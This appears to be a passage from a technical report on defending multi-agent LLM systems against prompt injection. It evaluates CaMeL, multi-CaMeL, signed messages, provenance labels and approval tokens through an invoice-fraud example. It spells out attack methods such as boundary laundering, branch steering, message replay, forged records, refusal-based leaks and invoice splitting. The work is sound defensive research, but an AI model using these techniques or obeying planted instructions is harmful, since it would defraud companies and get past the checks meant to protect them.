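Agents also delegate work, and an agent shouldn't gain rights in this way. Muruaga writes an agent's rights as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the kinds of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. If S_1 is the rights of the agent that delegates and S_2 the rights that the other agent's role allows, the other agent receives

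S_1 ⊓ S_2 = (R_1 ∩ R_2, A_1 ∩ A_2, D_1 ∩ D_2, X_1 ∪ X_2)

When one agent delegates a task to another, the receiving agent gets only the rights that both agents have, along with every prohibition on either. Suppose the orchestrator may use the supplier database and the payment system, and the retrieval agent's role covers the database and the web. After the orchestrator delegates a task to it, the retrieval agent can use only the database.

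The set X covers actions that are harmless on their own but harmful in combination. For example, an agent that may read bank details and send emails could leak those details by email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a system permits email at all, a planted instruction can make an agent send data out in a plausible message. Muruaga's program therefore records earlier actions and refuses any email that would complete a forbidden combination.

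Muruaga's tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, so they did not depend on an attack manipulating a model. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attacker's success rate at sending data out fell from 75–100% to 0%. A further rule, that every action must fit a task declared at the start, reduced the rate of successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The controls also lowered the share of users' tasks that the agents completed, by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points depending on the settings.

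Tool rights limit the damage from hijacked and compromised agents, but they don't stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly. Muruaga explicitly leaves this problem out. For example, a compromised risk agent can report a risk score of 31 instead of 62 without using a forbidden tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in Progent, a system for writing rules about tool calls. Progent's rules don't cover the text that agents write, which would include the risk score.

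### Signed messages

Paul and Nandy sign messages so that the receiver can detect later changes. They also attach a record of which agent wrote each message, for which task, and which agents contributed to it. The receiving program sets unsigned messages aside.

Along with the score, the signed text should name the invoice and the receiver and include a number that the sender never uses twice. If the risk agent's program signs only "score: 31", an attacker on the channel can save that message when it is sent about an honest, low-risk supplier and resend it when a risky supplier's invoice arrives, and the signature will still be valid.

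Signing messages stops an attacker who controls a message channel but has no valid key. An attacker who forges a tool output or rewrites a system prompt can still succeed, because a signature shows only who sent the message.

### Fixed routes between agents

The company can also fix which agent may call which:

retrieval agent → risk agent → orchestrator → payment program

If a hostile page causes the retrieval agent to try to contact the payment program, the software that carries the messages blocks the attempt. This prevents control-flow hijacking that needs an unplanned call, such as a request to run code during a task that involves no code. If the task does require the code agent, calls to that agent are allowed, so the attacker can use them too.

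ControlValve, which Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025, works out the routes separately for each task. Villa and colleagues describe its two stages. During planning, a model uses trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted calls and write plain-language rules for each connection. During the run, a program checks every action against the graph, and then a model judges whether the action's content and context satisfy the rules.

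Only the graph check is fully outside the models. The judge can make mistakes, and Villa and colleagues point out that the planning model may write rules that are too loose, which leaves a gap for the whole task. In the invoice system, a rule might require the risk agent to send the orchestrator a score for the right supplier, and a false score of 31 would satisfy that rule.

### Labels that follow the data

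Provenance records can help before an attack succeeds as well as in an investigation afterwards. The program labels every piece of data with its source and checks the labels before each important action. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, uses five levels of trust:

tool descriptions < untrusted tool outputs < trusted tool outputs < user input < system instructions

A value that comes from several sources gets the lowest of their trust levels. If the risk score depends on a trusted database and an ordinary web page, it gets the web page's level, and the program can refuse to pay on that basis. This works even if the page contains a false number rather than an instruction. But the level is based on the source, so a forged record in a database the company trusts still gets a high level.

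Labels can also spread too far. Once an agent has read a web page, anything it writes may depend on that page. A cautious program then has to give all the agent's later messages the page's low trust level, and it soon refuses many harmless actions or sends them to a person for approval.

A refusal can reveal information. In one of Chinaei's examples, an agent tries to read a protected file and learns that it lacks permission, which means the file exists. The agent can then email this fact to the attacker. No data has left the file, so ordinary labels miss the leak. Chinaei's system treats the tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by that refusal. It blocked the leak in a test, but the tests covered only one agent and three scenarios.

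### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, avoids some of this spread by keeping outside text away from the model that plans. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who wants it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

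1. A planning model reads the request, but no outside content. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the email to extract the address. It has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it with its source and with who may read it. The planning model never sees it.
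5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address's label against a rule. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's other messages. The program has no forwarding step, and nothing in the email can add one, a guarantee called control-flow integrity. The email can still supply the attacker's address in place of Bob's, since extracting an address is part of the plan. Only the rule in step 5 protects against that. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and Debenedetti and colleagues later added the labels and rules to protect against this kind of substitution.

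CaMeL doesn't protect against every attacker position. CaMeL and its extension, CaMeLoT, both trust the user's request, the system prompt and the outputs of some tools (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). If an attacker rewrites the system prompt, the planning model receives the attacker's instructions as trusted text.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected system's. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, later tested CaMeL's released code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival defence completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the test, so its own developers might get a better result.

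*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL with teams of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL has to commit to a plan before it sees any data. If a file is in an unexpected folder, an ordinary agent can look there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the planning model included that step in the plan. Planning in advance is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. The agents' plans contained about 41 tool calls and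 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

CaMeLoT checks a plan before any tool runs, which avoids wasting tool calls on a plan that breaks a rule. It maps every path the plan could take. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planning model, which can then repair the plan. The check doesn't help the planning model foresee what the data will contain.

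### Passing data between CaMeL agents

In the attack on three CaMeL agents described earlier, the notification agent's plan gained a step that emailed applicants' data to the attacker. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* traces this to the orchestrator's request, which put a summary of the database's contents in the same text as the task. Each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so the notification agent's planning model read the summary, including the planted instruction, as a trusted request.

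The paper calls this boundary laundering. It proves that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee control-flow integrity for any team that has a tool with untrusted outputs and agents that can use those outputs to write each other's tasks.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into two parts. One contains the task, which the next agent's planning model reads. The other contains values, such as the summary, which that model can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter blocks the request if the task depends on any tool output, and it preserves the labels on the values.

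The table gives attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with 949 attempts per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

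Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. The two strongest models resisted nearly all the attacks without CaMeL, so it added little for them in this test. An adaptive attacker might do better against the models alone, but CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL in each agent, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL works only for teams in which each agent takes its tasks from one other agent, so a debate between equal agents would need a different design.

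### Why a false score still passes

A multi-CaMeL plan for the invoice could contain these two lines:

if score < 40: pay the invoice

otherwise: refuse the invoice

The planning model wrote both lines before the system read any data, so both outcomes are part of the plan. A false score of 31 leads to payment without adding a step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with adverts that imitated cookie notices. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's website.

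Wrong data can also pass through a plan when there is no attacker. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The agent that had asked for the data didn't notice and continued with its plan.

Rules about labels help only if they cover the value that the attacker changed. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example of a rule for payments:

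AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount is tainted. It would stop a payment to an account number taken from an email. It would also stop any payment whose amount comes from the supplier's invoice, so the company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order instead. The rule doesn't cover the risk score, which is neither a recipient nor an amount.

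The company could add a rule that the score must also come from trusted data. It would then have to label the supplier database as trusted or untrusted, and that label would cover forged and genuine records alike. The rule would let a forged record pass if the database were labeled trusted, and would block legitimate payments as well if it were labeled untrusted.

The interpreter may also fail to record what a value depends on. Suppose the plan sets "approved" to "yes" and changes it to "no" if the score is 40 or higher. A false score of 31 prevents the change, so "approved" stays "yes" and keeps its trusted label even though its value depended on the score. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and that multi-CaMeL has the same weakness.

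*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a defence that checks the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text or the effects of a request that looks valid.

### Confirmation before an irreversible action

A payment is hard to reverse, so the company can require confirmation from outside the system. In Muruaga's design, an agent can't take a high-impact action without a token from a separate approval service. The token should be valid only for the exact recipient, account and amount approved, or an attacker could get approval for one payment and use it for another.

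Independent confirmation can stop an attack from any of the three positions, but only if the person confirming has evidence that the attacker hasn't tampered with. A clerk who sees a score of 31 and no objections will probably approve the payment. The clerk could instead get a second score from a credit agency, or check the account by calling the supplier on a number from the original contract.

These checks take time, and Willison warns that people who receive too many approval requests may start to accept them all. The company would probably ask for confirmation only on large or unusual payments, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay under it.

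### A claimed fall from 31.2% to 4.2%

Paul and Nandy tested four defences on their six-agent system for financial documents. Two were message signing and tool rights. A third, sanitization, checks each message's format and length and uses a classifier to find instructions. The fourth looks for unusual patterns in the agents' communication, such as a message to an unexpected receiver.

The table gives the success rates for the four groups of attacks, which contain three, four, four and three kinds. The last column is the average over all 14 kinds, calculated from the other columns.

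| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Agent messages | Orchestrator manipulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitization | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tool rights | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Pattern detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
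| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report 4.2% for all four defences together, but their own table gives

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 14 = 3.2%

The same calculation reproduces the reported 31.2% for the system without the defences, so a different weighting is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The defences look slightly worse in the reported total than in the table, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt the precision of both the total and the table.

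The four combined rates are also odd, because none corresponds to a whole number of attempts. For example, 50 attempts at each kind of attack makes 200 through agent messages, and 1.2% of 200 is 2.4. Paul and Nandy may have averaged over repeated tests, but they don't describe this.

The result for message signing is the hardest to explain. In this study, the attacker controls content that agents read but not the agents themselves. A hijacked agent's harmful messages would still carry valid signatures, so signing should do little to stop them. One of the four attacks in this group floods the receiver with long text and succeeded 28% of the time. Paul and Nandy don't list it among the attacks that signing prevents. If it still succeeded at that rate with signing, the group's average would be at least 7%, yet they report 2.8%. Perhaps they tested signing by putting harmful messages directly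 on the channel without a valid signature, in which case they measured protection against a different attacker.

The choice of attack texts probably exaggerates the fall too. The researchers revised texts that failed to overcome the instructions in the system prompts, then tested the defences with a fixed set, so the attacks were adapted to the unprotected system but not to the protected one. The rates are also the highest among three models from 2024, so the starting rate is probably too high for current models. All four attacks through tool outputs contained instructions, so the 4.6% doesn't apply to a forged score.

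The defences added 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds. The classifier also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, which could be a more serious problem. If the errors are independent, a run with 15 harmless messages would have about a 29% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). The evaluation doesn't report how many harmless tasks the protected system completed.

### The invoice under all the controls

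Suppose the company now applies all these controls to the $48,000 invoice. Each agent has only the tools it needs, the routes are fixed, and the agents' programs sign their messages. Multi-CaMeL separates plans from data and treats the supplier database as trusted. For payments over $10,000, a clerk calls the supplier to confirm the account and the amount.

| What the attacker does | What happens |
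|---|---|
| Plants an instruction to pay a second account | The plan has no such step, so the system doesn't pay it |
| Changes the score from 62 to 31 between agents | The signature check fails |
| Replaces the supplier's bank account in the record | The clerk discovers it on the phone |
| Removes the three disputes from the record | The company pays |
| Rewrites the risk agent's prompt so that it reports 31 | The company pays |

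In the last two cases, the messages have valid signatures, the agents use only permitted tools, and the money goes to the right account. The phone call doesn't help, because the supplier, who may be the attacker, does want $48,000.

A second score from the credit agency would stop this payment, but not a payment where the attacker needs to change the score by only a few points.

The supplier could also split the bill into five invoices of $9,600, so that none of them reaches the clerk. Muruaga's design limits the total effect of an agent's actions, but only within one session. If the company processes each invoice in a new session, the limit resets, so the payment system would have to keep a running total for each supplier.
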